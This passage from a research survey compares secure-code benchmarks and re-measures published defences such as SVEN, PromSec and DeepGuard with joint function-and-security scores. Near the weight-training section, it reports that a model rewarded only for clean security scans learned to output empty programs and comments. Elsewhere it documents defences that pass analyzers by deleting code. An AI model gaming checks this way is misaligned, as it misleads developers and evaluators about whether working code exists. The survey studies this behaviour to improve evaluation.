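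CWEval avoids this problem by using only dynamic security tests. It has 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in Python, JavaScript, Go, C and C++. Peng and colleagues kept most tasks free of outside libraries, so they could use a language model to translate a task and its tests into another language and then correct the translation by hand. Eleven tasks exist only in C because they concern memory errors. The human work each task requires limits the size of the benchmark.

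*SeCodePLT* (2024) addresses that limit by checking a smaller set of seed tasks by hand and automatically generating more tasks from them. Each seed contains a description, a vulnerable program, a repaired version, and tests for both function and security. It can also include a reminder that names the risk, for example by stressing access control.

For Python, the researchers wrote the seeds from scratch, guided by reports of real vulnerabilities. For C and C++, they extracted functions from real projects with known crashes. To get functional tests, they ran the repaired program on many automatically generated variations of the input that had caused the crash and kept those that didn't crash it. For Java, they used an existing suite of test programs and replaced function names that revealed the answer, such as `good` and `bad`, with random strings.

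A language model then rewords each description three times. For each new description, another step produces three versions of the code by changing names or reordering interchangeable instructions, so one seed can yield ten samples. The researchers keep a new sample only if the vulnerable and repaired versions both still work and only the repaired one passes the security tests. They also discard near-copies. This leaves more than 5,900 samples in 44 risk categories, and people have checked about 1,600 of them. *aiXamine* (2025) describes an earlier version with 1,345 samples, all in Python, and some papers still quote that size.

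The rewording makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering a published task, but it doesn't add new security problems. A model that misses an access check in one version will therefore probably miss it in all ten.

Evaluations that use a paired benchmark do not always report a joint score. *aiXamine*, a suite that combines many safety tests, includes SeCodePLT with its functional tests but reports only the percentage of secure responses as its primary score.

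### Whole web backends: BaxBench

A web application has many more places for a mistake than a function that returns a redirect address. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) asks models to write complete backends, the server programs that handle requests from a website or app. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 scenarios, such as a message board or a store for credit card numbers, with each of 14 web frameworks, which are libraries that provide the basic structure of a server. The tasks cover six languages: Python, JavaScript, Go, PHP, Ruby and Rust.

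The description specifies the requests that the backend must accept and the responses it must return. Tests send requests to the running server without inspecting the code, so the same tests work in all 14 frameworks. Vero and colleagues can therefore measure how the choice of framework affects function and security.

In the simplest scenario, a calculator, the server receives an arithmetic expression as text and returns the result. In many languages the quickest solution is to pass the text to the language's `eval` function, which runs any code a visitor sends. The scenario's description doesn't mention this danger. Security experts wrote exploits for each scenario, targeting 3.3 CWEs on average, and the benchmark software runs them against each backend. A backend counts as secure only if all the attacks fail. Most attacks use ordinary requests, but some also inspect what the server leaves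 behind, for instance by searching its database for badly protected passwords.

The team found these attacks by starting from a list of suspected weaknesses and extending it by studying backends written by people and by GPT-4o. They grouped the weaknesses under 13 CWEs, chosen to be severe and not to overlap, so having fewer CWEs than CWEval doesn't by itself mean the benchmark covers less.

The size of these tasks makes interventions harder to evaluate. A backend can fail because the model misconfigured an unfamiliar framework, which has little to do with security. If few backends work, the conditional security score is also based on few programs. CWEval's small tasks largely avoid both problems, but they can't test whether a model protects every part of an application.

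### Natural-language tasks: DualGauge

Patir and colleagues remove nearly all technical cues from their prompts. They describe each of their benchmark's 307 tasks only in natural language, without unfinished code or a fixed framework, and add only the name of a programming language, so far Python, C++ or JavaScript. The tasks cover 90 CWEs and are derived from CodeGuard+, SecurityEval and CyberSecEval, but the researchers rewrote them so heavily that the median task shares 0.7% of its five-word sequences with its source.

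Both test suites come from the same description. Three language models propose tests, and human reviewers correct them, remove duplicates and fill gaps. Each task ends up with about six functional and six security tests. In one task, a function must read a file from a given folder and parse it as YAML, a common format for configuration files. If the file is missing or invalid, the function must return a fixed error message. The functional tests include an empty file, a valid list and a missing file. One security test uses a file written to run code when the program loads it. Another passes the path `../../etc/passwd`, which points to a file outside the folder, and a third uses a small file that could expand until it exhausts the computer's memory.

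In these benchmarks, a security test specifies an attack and the effect it must not have, but doesn't prescribe a defence. For path traversal, Patir and colleagues accept a program that rejects the request, or one that resolves the path and confirms that it stays inside the folder. They fail a program that listed the contents of `/usr/bin`. It had joined the folder name to the user's path with a standard Python function, which discards the folder name if the user's path is absolute.

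In such cases, the output alone is often not enough to judge whether a program is secure. In another example, two programs return the same empty result for a hostile path, but one opens the forbidden file before failing and the other rejects the path without opening it. Patir and colleagues therefore record which lines of the program run and give this trace, the code and the expected behaviour to a language model that acts as judge. The judge can handle attacks for which no simple check exists, but its mistakes affect the score.

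The open format also makes functional failures harder to interpret. Patir and colleagues examined 15 such failures by hand and found that 14 were due to the form of the answer, such as an unexpected wrapper around the result or a command-line tool where the tests expected a server. A low pass rate can therefore mean that the model guessed the interface wrongly. CWEval largely avoids this problem by specifying the inputs and outputs in a function signature, but this makes its prompts less like casual requests to a chatbot.

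### Repositories, conversations and agents

Programmers usually add code to an existing project, and the information needed to make that code safe may be in another file. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the image library libjpeg-turbo, whose GIF reader once failed to check for images with a width of zero and could divide by zero as a result. The library's readers for other formats had the check. The researchers removed the faulty code and asked GPT-5.4 to write a replacement. When they showed the model excerpts from the project that lacked the check, its code worked on normal images but was open to attack in every run. When the excerpts included the check from another reader, the model reproduced it and its code was secure in every run.

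Benchmarks built on repositories, the folders that hold a project's files, usually start from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue of individual flaws in real software, whereas the CWE lists types of flaw. The project's code before the fix serves as the insecure reference solution, and the code after the fix serves as the secure one. The researchers delete the affected code and describe what it should do.

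Several benchmarks from 2025 use real repositories. In SecRepoBench, a model or agent completes missing code in a project. An agent is a model with tools to search files, run commands and revise its work. Patir and colleagues list SecRepoBench as having executable tests for both function and security. SecureAgentBench turns commits that fixed vulnerabilities into tasks for agents, and Patir and colleagues credit it with only partial dynamic testing for security. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that SecureAgentBench has 105 tasks in C and C++ and requires about 43 lines of new code on average. They report that SusVibes, a similar benchmark, has 186 Python tasks and requires 175 lines on average.

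MT-Sec, also from 2025, extends paired testing to conversations. It turns each existing single-prompt task into a series of requests and reuses the original tests, so researchers can compare a model's results on the same task in one turn and in several. A single-prompt benchmark can't show whether a model loses an earlier safeguard when a user asks for a change.

CASE-Bench, by Yu and colleagues, has the most thorough checks of the newer benchmarks. Its 145 tasks come from 51 projects in seven languages and cover 28 CWEs. The median gap is only ten lines long. The researchers test two programs besides the vulnerable and repaired versions. One is a secure solution written by a reviewer who hasn't seen the official fix, which shows whether the tests accept a different defence. It passed in 143 of the 145 tasks. The other is a deny-all program, which refuses every request and, like the empty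 `unsubscribe` function, is secure but useless. It must fail the functional tests, and the researchers had to strengthen the tests for six tasks before it did.

They also recorded where a model could find the security requirements for each task. For 38 tasks, the description and the file to be edited are enough. For 99, the model also needs other parts of the repository. For the remaining eight, neither the description nor the repository contains the necessary information, so failing one of them is weak evidence of carelessness.

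Wu and colleagues vary how much code an agent must write. For each of 150 vulnerabilities, the agent must rewrite the affected functions in one task, whole files in another and a larger part of the project in a third. This gives 450 tasks covering seven languages and 24 CWEs. Agents completed fewer tasks as the scope grew, but the share that was both functional and secure stayed level or rose. The researchers suggest that when the gap is small, the surrounding code leads an agent back to the original, vulnerable design, while an agent that starts afresh can choose its own. Results from one scope may therefore not apply to another.

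Agents can also search for the answer, which is rarely a problem with a plain model. Wu and colleagues therefore remove the project's history, cached copies and revealing comments, cut off network access, and hide the tests. When the agent stops, they copy only the files it was allowed to edit into a fresh environment for grading. They also rewrote tests from an earlier collection because some only inspected the source text, so a program could pass just by including a suitable comment. To catch this flaw, they paste the official fix into the vulnerable program as comments and require the result to fail.

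Some repository benchmarks assess security without running attacks. *RealSec-bench* (2026) evaluates function and security together in real projects, and Yu and colleagues classify it as judging security with static rules or a language model.

### Comparing the designs

The table covers the benchmarks described most fully above. LSCBench is the short name of Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

| Benchmark | Task unit | Languages | Functional oracle | Security oracle | Size | Security in the prompt |
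|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGuard+ | Unfinished program | C, C++, Python | Unit tests | Two static analyzers | 91 prompts, 34 CWEs | No, but some hints |
| CWEval | Function | Python, JavaScript, Go, C, C++ | Unit tests | Dynamic tests | 119 tasks, 31 CWEs | No |
| BaxBench | Web backend | Six | Requests to the server | Exploits | 392 tasks, 13 CWEs | None, general or specific |
| SeCodePLT | Mostly functions | Python, C, C++, Java | Tests | Mostly dynamic tests, some rules | 5,900 samples, 44 categories | Optional |
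| DualGauge | Natural-language task | Python, C++, JavaScript | Expected output | Model that reads execution traces | 307 tasks, 90 CWEs | Not in the published example |
| CASE-Bench | Gap in a repository | Seven | Tests | Exploits | 145 tasks, 28 CWEs | No |
| LSCBench | Function, file or larger part of a project | Seven | Hidden tests | Hidden exploits | 450 tasks, 24 CWEs | No |

The benchmarks' sizes are not directly comparable because many tasks are variations on the same problem. BaxBench's 392 tasks come from 28 scenarios and LSCBench's 450 from 150 vulnerabilities, while many of SeCodePLT's samples are rewordings. If a model misunderstands a BaxBench scenario, or one of the scenario's tests is faulty, the error can recur in all 14 of that scenario's tasks. Error margins that treat all 392 tasks as independent will then be too narrow. Six projects supplied 67 of Yu and colleagues'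 145 tasks, so they treat the project as the unit in their statistics.

The task unit also determines what a researcher can conclude about an intervention. When the task is a single function, everything relevant is in the prompt, so a change in the score after steering or fine-tuning most likely reflects a change in how the model writes code. In a repository, an agent must first find the right information. Yu and colleagues report that coding agents looked at the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. An intervention that makes a model better at applying safeguards could therefore show little benefit on repository tasks. A company choosing an agent could still use that result, because it depends on the whole system, but a researcher couldn't learn from it which part to improve.

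What a benchmark measures also depends on whether the prompt mentions security. A prompt with no reminder tests what a model does by default, while a general reminder tests what it can do when asked. Vero and colleagues also test a prompt that lists the exact weaknesses to avoid. They call it unrealistic, since users rarely know these in advance, and use it to estimate the most that prompting could achieve. The general reminder is also a useful control for more complex interventions. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, adding one sentence to the prompt raised the share of functional and secure solutions by more than 15 percentage points for three of four models. If a fine-tuned or steered model has only been shown to beat the base model without a reminder, its gain may be no larger than the reminder alone would produce.

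## Published defences measured again with joint scores

The published security rates of different defences are hard to compare because each comes from its own prompts and its own checker, as *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) points out. The original tests of SVEN and of SafeCoder, a later fine-tuning method from the same group, used CodeQL. Those of PromSec, which rewrites prompts, used Bandit for Python and SpotBugs for Java, while Fu and colleagues combined CodeQL with Sonar. When researchers reran these methods and checked function and security on the same programs, most of the reported gains shrank or turned into losses.

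### SVEN on the model it was built for

Fu and colleagues made the comparison closest to the original. They used the prefix that He and Vechev had released for CodeGen-2.7B and kept the original sampling method. For each of CodeGuard+'s 91 prompts, they generated ten programs with the prefix and ten without, and repeated the whole run with ten random seeds.

| | CodeGen-2.7B | With SVEN | Change in points |
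|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN-SR | 53.7% | 71.9% | +18.3 |
| pass@1 | 49.9% | 43.0% | −6.9 |
| secure-pass@1 | 26.1% | 29.1% | +3.1 |
| Works but is vulnerable | 23.8% | 13.8% | −10.0 |

The last row is pass@1 minus secure-pass@1, which is the share of programs that worked but were vulnerable. With the prefix, this share fell by ten percentage points, while the share of working, secure programs rose by three points and the share of programs that didn't work rose by seven.

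SVEN raised the secure share of working programs from 52% to 68%, so a developer who discards everything that fails the functional tests would keep fewer vulnerable programs, but also fewer programs overall. Changing the decoder did more for the joint score than the prefix did. When Fu and colleagues switched the unaltered model to beam sampling, which keeps several partial programs at each step, its secure-pass@1 rose to 33.8%, while its SVEN-SR barely changed.

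The three-point gain is larger than the variation between seeds, since the 95% interval around each score is about ±0.8 points. Those intervals don't account for the choice of prompts, though, and results vary widely from prompt to prompt. Of the prompts, 33 belong to the nine CWEs covered by SVEN's training data. On 11 of these, the prefix lowered secure-pass@1 without lowering SVEN-SR. On one prompt, which asks for a web page that greets a visitor by name, SVEN-SR rose from 22.8% to 100% while secure-pass@1 fell from 18% to 4%.

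The largest fall, 74 points, came on the `unsubscribe` prompt, the same task (since rewritten for a local database) on which He and Vechev had found nothing but secure programs. One of SVEN's answers opens the database and then runs a single command:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT ?", (email,))
```

This line has the form of a parameterised query, but it only hands back the address it receives, and the subscriber stays on the list. SVEN's comments-only answer to the task of pinging a web address reads, slightly shortened:

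```python
def ping():
    url = request.args.get('url')
    # the first argument is the URL to ping
    # ...
    # the third argument is the number of times
    # .....
```

This is valid Python, so it raises SVEN-SR as much as a real repair would.

SVEN also did worse on weaknesses outside its training data. With beam sampling, its secure-pass@1 was 51.1% on the 33 prompts for trained CWEs and 27.9% on the other 58. Fu and colleagues conclude that prefix tuning doesn't generalise to new weaknesses. The figures fit that conclusion, but the other 58 prompts could simply be harder. Ruling that out would require the unaltered model's scores on both groups.

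Fu and colleagues found that SVEN produced a small gain rather than the large one reported earlier. They had a rival method to promote, constrained decoding, but the comparison was fair to SVEN because they used its released prefix on its original model.

### Four methods on more than two thousand tasks

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) tested constrained decoding, under the name CodeGuard+, alongside SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. It is the conference version of the 2025 study that introduced the SAFE score.

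PromSec works in a loop in which a language model writes a program and Bandit scans it. If Bandit finds a problem, PromSec converts the program into graphs of its structure, control flow and data flow (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026, *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*). A trained network edits the graphs to remove the problem. The language model then turns the edited program into a new prompt and generates code from it, and the loop continues until Bandit finds no problems or the attempts run out. The loop includes no functional tests. PromSec's developers checked function afterwards, mainly by comparing the graphs before and after, which had an average similarity of 0.89. They also ran 20 programs on random inputs and all passed, which rules out a failure rate much above 14%, but only for similar programs.

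Dai and colleagues used two sets of Python tasks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 general programming tasks with an average of 5.6 tests each. SecCodePLT+ extends an early version of SeCodePLT that lacked the necessary functional tests. To create these tests, the researchers had a language model propose inputs, ran each task's reference solution on them, and recorded the outputs as the expected answers. This gave about 7.5 tests per task. A program counted as secure only if CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all found no problems.

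The study covers five open models and two commercial ones, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. Only PromSec works without access to a model's internals or its decoder, so it is the only method that could be used on the commercial models. The table shows how each method changed secure-pass@1 on BigCodeBench, measured in Cohen's d, which divides the change by the spread of the individual results. A value of 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one. A dash means the method was not applicable.

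| Model | SVEN | SafeCoder | Constrained decoding | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | −0.24 | −0.18 | +0.18 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −0.10 | no clear change | no clear change | −0.51 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | −0.18 | −0.12 | no clear change | −0.37 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.08 | −0.21 | +0.34 | −0.09 |
| StarCoder-1B | no clear change | −0.10 | no clear change | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | – | – | – | −0.17 |
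| GPT-4o | – | – | – | no clear change |

Of the 21 combinations, 13 show a clear loss, six no clear change and two a clear gain. PromSec cut secure-pass@1 by more than half on Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder.

Both gains came from constrained decoding, and both need qualification. Dai and colleagues chose the constraints for each task from the weaknesses that the scanners had found in the base model's answer, so the decoder had information that a user normally lacks. CodeLlama and Mistral are also the two models whose constrained output mostly had faulty indentation, which the researchers corrected with a script before testing. If the base models' code needed the same correction and didn't receive it, part of the gain is due to the script.

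GPT-3.5 is the most informative test of PromSec because it was the default model in the original paper. Bandit found no issues in 75.4% of GPT-3.5's programs without PromSec and 84.7% with it, and Bearer's figure rose by a similar amount. But pass@1 fell from 50.8% to 31.7%, and secure-pass@1 fell from 32.2% to 24.5%. SAFE@1, which gives credit for passing some of the tests, fell from 0.4445 to 0.381, a drop of 14%, although the paper reporting these scores gives it as 28%.

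As with SVEN, the share of working programs that were secure rose, from 63% to 77%. GPT-4o's share rose by about as much. Its pass@1 fell from 60.4% to 46.2%, while its secure-pass@1 fell only from 37.7% to 35.6%, a drop that could be chance. For GPT-4o, PromSec mostly removed working but vulnerable programs and replaced almost none of them with programs that were both working and secure. A team that can't review its code might accept that result, but it doesn't help a developer who wants more usable programs.

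Only two of the 21 combinations clearly changed secure-pass@1 on SecCodePLT+, but the others may still have done harm. Even GPT-4o's secure-pass@1 is only 4.0% on these tasks. With a rate that low and 1,201 tasks, a method would have to shift the score by about 1.6 points, or 40% of its value, for the change to be distinguishable from chance. The way the tests were made may also lower the scores, because a program fails if it handles an unspecified case differently from the reference solution.

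### Removed code and junk code

To find out how the methods broke working programs, Dai and colleagues read the code that one model, DeepSeek-Coder, wrote for BigCodeBench. The unaltered model had written a working but vulnerable program for 146 tasks. The researchers examined every one of these tasks where a method's program passed the analyzers but no longer worked, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

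| | SVEN | SafeCoder | Constrained decoding | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became secure but stopped working | 69 | 20 | 31 | 63 |
| Code removed | 52 | 12 | 21 | 58 |
| Junk output | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Code for some other task | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Still vulnerable, missed by the analyzers | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Other, such as missing imports | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In 92% of the PromSec cases and 75% of the SVEN cases, the vulnerable lines had been removed, often along with the rest of the function. Less often, the output was junk, such as the word "task" repeated over and over. An analyzer reports no vulnerabilities in either kind of output.

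These percentages describe only programs that had stopped working, so they don't show how often a method deletes code in general. Across the 146 tasks as a whole, PromSec removed the vulnerable code and broke the program on 40%, SVEN on 36%, constrained decoding on 14% and SafeCoder on 8%.

Some of the tasks may leave little alternative to deletion. In one, a function must create files in a directory that the caller names. Dai and colleagues count the working solution as vulnerable to path traversal because it doesn't check the directory. A proper check needs a list of permitted locations, which isn't in the task description. The easiest way to get a clean scan is to stop writing files, so a loop that runs until the scanner finds nothing will tend to produce code that doesn't write them. A low joint score on such a task is therefore partly due to how the task is specified.

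The methods also broke programs that already worked and passed all three analyzers. DeepSeek-Coder had written 222 such programs. Of the new programs for the same tasks, 155 with PromSec and 132 with SVEN were still secure but no longer worked. The PromSec figure is hard to explain from the method's design, because PromSec is supposed to stop as soon as Bandit finds nothing, and all 222 original programs had passed Bandit.

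Some of the damage may be due to chance. Unless a model always picks the most likely token, a second run without any intervention also turns some working programs into failures. A comparison that starts from the first run's successes attributes all such failures to the intervention. A second run of the base model would help estimate how many occur by chance, but this control is missing. It would not change the losses in secure-pass@1, because that score also counts tasks that went from failure to success.

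A few programs moved the other way, from secure to vulnerable. When asked to copy a spreadsheet to a new file and read it, Qwen2.5-Coder did so safely with a data library. Under constrained decoding, it instead passed the file names to the operating system's copy command, where an attacker can use a malicious file name to run other commands. The highest rate in the study is for PromSec with DeepSeek-Coder on SecCodePLT+, where 24% of the secure, working programs became vulnerable but still worked. That is about ten programs out of only 41, because the base model had solved so few of these tasks.

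### From 98.5% to 13.3% on CodeSecEval

The widest gaps between a security rate and a joint score come from tests by Tessa and colleagues. They ran SVEN on small CodeGen models, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and PromSec on GPT-3.5-Turbo, using CodeSecEval, a benchmark of 180 Python tasks covering 44 types of vulnerability. Each task has a single set of tests that checks function and security together. They also ran CodeQL and Bandit and asked GPT-4o to judge each program. SVEN and SafeCoder sometimes returned no program. The percentages in this table are shares of all expected programs, including the missing ones, but the last row counts only programs that were produced and then failed to run correctly.

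| Share of expected programs | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced at all | 79.4% | 73.4% | 100% |
| Clean according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Clean according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Passed the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Did not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analyzers overestimate security by a factor of 7 to 21. They count a program as secure and functional only if it passes both analyzers, the model judge and the tests. This rule could produce a wide gap by itself, since each added check can only reduce the number of programs that qualify.

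The rule makes little difference here. PromSec scores 98.5% under CodeQL and 13.3% under the tests alone. Adding the other checkers could lower the score by at most another 13.3 points, so the tests account for at least 86% of the total drop. Their share is at least 91% for SVEN and at least 95% for SafeCoder.

The printed results for full agreement, which requires a program to pass every check including the tests, can't be right. They are 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec, but only 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3% of programs passed the tests. The printed results for SVEN and SafeCoder almost equal GPT-4o's figures, which suggests that the calculation left the tests out.

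Broken code makes up only part of the gap. For PromSec, 60.0% of the programs didn't run correctly, and another 26.7% ran but failed a test. The tests combine function and security, so a program in this second group may be vulnerable or may just return the wrong answer. Tessa and colleagues say in their abstract that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs didn't work, but these are percentages of all expected outputs, whether or not an analyzer had passed them.

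Examples from Tessa and colleagues show that a program can fail the tests and still keep some of its intended purpose. For a task about reading data from a web request, PromSec produced code that treats the request as a dictionary. The program crashes because the test supplies a different kind of object. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o had all classified it as secure. Another task required a function named `create_private_key`, but PromSec wrote a short script that generates and prints a key. The script works, but it fails the tests because it doesn't define the function. Tessa and colleagues attribute this to drift, since each round of the loop rewrites the prompt and can lose details such as a function's name.

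One of the failures seems to be the result of a faulty test. The prompt for a login function asks the model to decode a token and load it with Python's pickle module, which is unsafe on untrusted data. The test supplies a token in JSON, which pickle can't read, so any program that follows the prompt fails, as SVEN's did. One task is little evidence about the other 179, but when only 3% to 13% of programs pass, a few tests like this can change the result noticeably. SafeCoder's 3.0% is about 20 programs, which could all come from two tasks because each task gets ten attempts.

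The study also has no base-model result on CodeSecEval. Without any prefix, CodeGen-2.7B solved 14% of HumanEval's problems at the first attempt, so SVEN's 5.8% on harder tasks could be close to what the same model would score without the prefix. The results show that CodeQL's verdict is a poor guide to whether these programs pass the tests, but they don't support Tessa and colleagues' further conclusion that the security methods damaged function. The base-model comparisons in the other two studies are better evidence for that. When Tessa and colleagues reworded the prompts or reversed the security advice in them, even fewer programs passed the tests with each of the three methods.

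A newer version of the benchmark would allow a cleaner repeat. *Toward Secure Code Generation* describes this version as having 255 tasks covering 77 CWEs, with separate tests for function and for security.

### Old models and borrowed settings

All the models in these studies are now either small or old. Dai and colleagues chose theirs to match the papers they were checking, and the strongest is GPT-4o. In their position paper, Tessa and colleagues warn against assuming that results from models such as CodeGen-350M hold for commercial systems. That warning applies to the damage measured here as much as to the gains first reported. PromSec broke 77% of Qwen2.5-Coder's secure, working programs on BigCodeBench but only 17% of GPT-4o's. A stronger model may be better at rebuilding a program from a distorted prompt, in which case current models would lose less, but these studies can't establish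 how much less.

Moving a method to a new setting can also weaken it. He and Vechev released SVEN prefixes for the CodeGen, InCoder and SantaCoder models, and a prefix made for one model doesn't fit another. To test SVEN on CodeLlama or Mistral, a researcher has to train a new prefix, and its quality depends on choices that He and Vechev made for other models. SVEN gained three points in secure-pass@1 on CodeGen-2.7B and lost ground on four of the five models that Dai and colleagues tried. The new prefixes may be part of the reason, but so may the different analyzers and the tasks, most of which lie far from the nine weaknesses in SVEN's training data. A change of model is a weaker explanation for PromSec's result, since PromSec lost ground on its own default model.

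Measuring a defence again can refute a particular claim, such as that SVEN makes CodeGen-2.7B much better at writing secure code with little loss of function, but it can't show that prefix tuning or prompt rewriting must fail. None of the four methods used functional tests to decide which programs to prefer, in training or while generating code.

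## Experiments that change model weights

Most methods that change a model's weights for security still train on pairs of programs, as SVEN did. In a change from earlier work, several of the 2026 studies report pass@1, secure-pass@1 and the conditional score for the same programs before and after training. With those numbers, a reader can work out whether a gain came from safer code or from more working code.

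### Learning from pairs of programs

Each pair consists of a vulnerable program and a repaired one that do the same job and usually differ in a line or two. For example, the vulnerable program might build an SQL command by concatenating strings where the repaired one uses a parameterised query. Ordinary fine-tuning on the repaired program raises the probability of every token in it. Most of those tokens also occur in the vulnerable program, so most of the training has little to do with security.

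SVEN therefore concentrates on the tokens that differ and, for all the others, only keeps the probabilities close to the base model's.

*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeCoder as combining a functionality loss, a loss on secure programs and an "unlikelihood" loss on vulnerable ones. The functionality loss comes from general coding examples mixed into the training data. For a token with probability P, minimizing the usual loss, −log P, makes the token more likely, while minimizing the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − P), makes it less likely.

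In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning did little to separate secure from vulnerable code. They trained one copy of a model on the secure programs and another on the vulnerable ones, then compared the weight changes. In Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 96% of the changes had the same sign in both copies, so the two had mostly learned the same thing, presumably the general style of the training programs. Agreement fell to 17% with localized preference optimization (LPO), a 2025 method that concentrates on the tokens that differ between the secure and vulnerable programs. In the two StarCoder2 models, agreement stayed near 50%, about what two unrelated changes would give.

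Training for security can damage function because the same weights serve every programming task, and because writing less code is an easy way to avoid vulnerabilities. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that in early experiments, a model rewarded only for clean scans learned to write empty programs and comments. Penalizing departures from the base model, as in SVEN, or training on general coding data, as in SafeCoder, makes this less likely, but models trained with either method still lost function when researchers re-measured them.

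### DeepGuard and its token bias

Huang and colleagues observe that fine-tuning usually takes its signal from a model's last layer. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to recognise vulnerable code. In four of five models, the classifiers' confidence peaked partway through the network and was 14% to 63% lower at the last layer.

DeepGuard combines the activations of the model's top four layers using learned weights. A small network, the analyzer, turns this combination into a security score for each token. Training pushes the average score of the secure program above that of the vulnerable one by a set margin. It also includes the ordinary loss on secure code and a penalty for departing from the base model. The trainable part is a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the frozen weights.

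DeepGuard also adds a bias to the score of each token in the vocabulary during generation. The bias is proportional to a tally kept during training, which goes up when the token occurs in a secure program and down when it occurs in a vulnerable one. The bias is stronger when the analyzer rates the prompt as risky.

Huang and colleagues tested five models on 18 CodeGuard+ scenarios, with CodeQL as the security oracle and 100 programs per scenario. Because their conditional score is the pooled version, any change in secure-pass@1 splits into two parts:

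```
from function = change in pass@1 × mean of the two conditional scores
from security = change in conditional score × mean of the two pass@1 values
```

| DeepGuard, base → trained | pass@1 | Conditional score | secure-pass@1 | From function | From security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 91.0 → 86.7% | 76.5 → 93.2% | 69.6 → 80.8% | −3.7 | +14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 80.9 → 83.2% | 76.5 → 88.2% | 61.9 → 73.4% | +1.8 | +9.6 |
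| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 81.7 → 81.1% | 69.8 → 84.9% | 57.0 → 68.8% | −0.5 | +12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 91.4 → 88.5% | 75.3 → 79.5% | 68.8 → 70.4% | −2.2 | +3.8 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 84.9 → 86.6% | 72.8 → 93.2% | 61.8 → 80.7% | +1.4 | +17.5 |

The gains come almost entirely from better security, and function falls slightly on three models. In Huang and colleagues' results, constrained decoding has a higher conditional score than DeepGuard on both DeepSeek models, although they write that DeepGuard has the best such score on all five models.

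The changed weights may account for little of the gain in secure-pass@1. When Huang and colleagues switched off the token bias on Seed-Coder-8B, secure-pass@1 fell to 61.5%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.8%. On this model, at least, the whole gain depended on the bias. Applying the same bias to the untrained model would show whether the new weights contribute anything, but Huang and colleagues do not report that test.

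The bias also lowers scores on ordinary tasks. On HumanEval, Seed-Coder's pass@1 was 77.4% before training, 79.6% after training without the bias and 72.1% after training with it. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B fell from 34.8% to 24.5% with the bias. Huang and colleagues suggest turning the bias off when general function matters more, but Seed-Coder would then lose its entire security gain.

The layer argument also does not fully match DeepGuard's design, because in the four models whose signal peaks early, the peak lies outside the top four layers that DeepGuard reads. Combining layers did help on Seed-Coder, where secure-pass@1 rose from 73.8% with the last layer alone to 80.2% with two layers and 80.7% with four.

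### Adding and subtracting weight changes

Wang and colleagues leave decoding alone. Their method, SecVecCoder, uses task vectors, which are differences between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of its base model. They train one copy to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code, then combine the two:

```
secure vector   = W_secure − W_base
insecure vector = W_vulnerable − W_base
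W_new = W_base + secure vector − 1.5 × insecure vector
```

The calculation happens once, and the resulting model runs at the same speed as the original. Subtracting what a model learns from vulnerable code is meant to move it further from writing such code than training on secure code alone would.

Both copies come from LPO on SVEN's 803 pairs. For the secure copy, the loss is:

```
score(program) = (1/length) × sum of log P over the tokens that differ
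Δ = 10 × (score(secure program) − score(vulnerable program))
loss = −log σ(Δ − 5.4)
       − 0.05 × (1/length) × sum of log P over the secure program's other tokens
```

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the first term shrinks as the model's preference for the secure version grows past the margin of 5.4. The second term preserves the rest of the program. The vulnerable copy gets the opposite preference.

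Wang and colleagues used 17 of the CodeGuard+ scenarios, again with CodeQL and 100 programs each:

| SecVecCoder, base → new | pass@1 | Conditional score | secure-pass@1 | From function | From security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 88.8 → 91.5% | 74.9 → 98.8% | 66.5 → 90.4% | +2.3 | +21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.2 → 97.2% | 73.9 → 98.8% | 60.0 → 96.0% | +13.8 | +22.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 82.9 → 80.9% | 69.5 → 90.7% | 57.6 → 73.4% | −1.6 | +17.4 |
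| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 87.8 → 84.2% | 75.3 → 81.0% | 66.1 → 68.2% | −2.8 | +4.9 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 89.4 → 89.2% | 68.5 → 83.9% | 61.2 → 74.8% | −0.2 | +13.8 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 88.2 → 88.4% | 66.0 → 79.9% | 58.2 → 70.6% | +0.1 | +12.3 |

Improved security accounts for nearly all of the gain on five models and most of it on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Subtracting the insecure vector matters more than adding the secure one. Secure-pass@1 fell by an average of 11.1 points without the subtraction and 8.0 without the addition. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, adding the secure vector alone gave 64.0%, worse than the base model.

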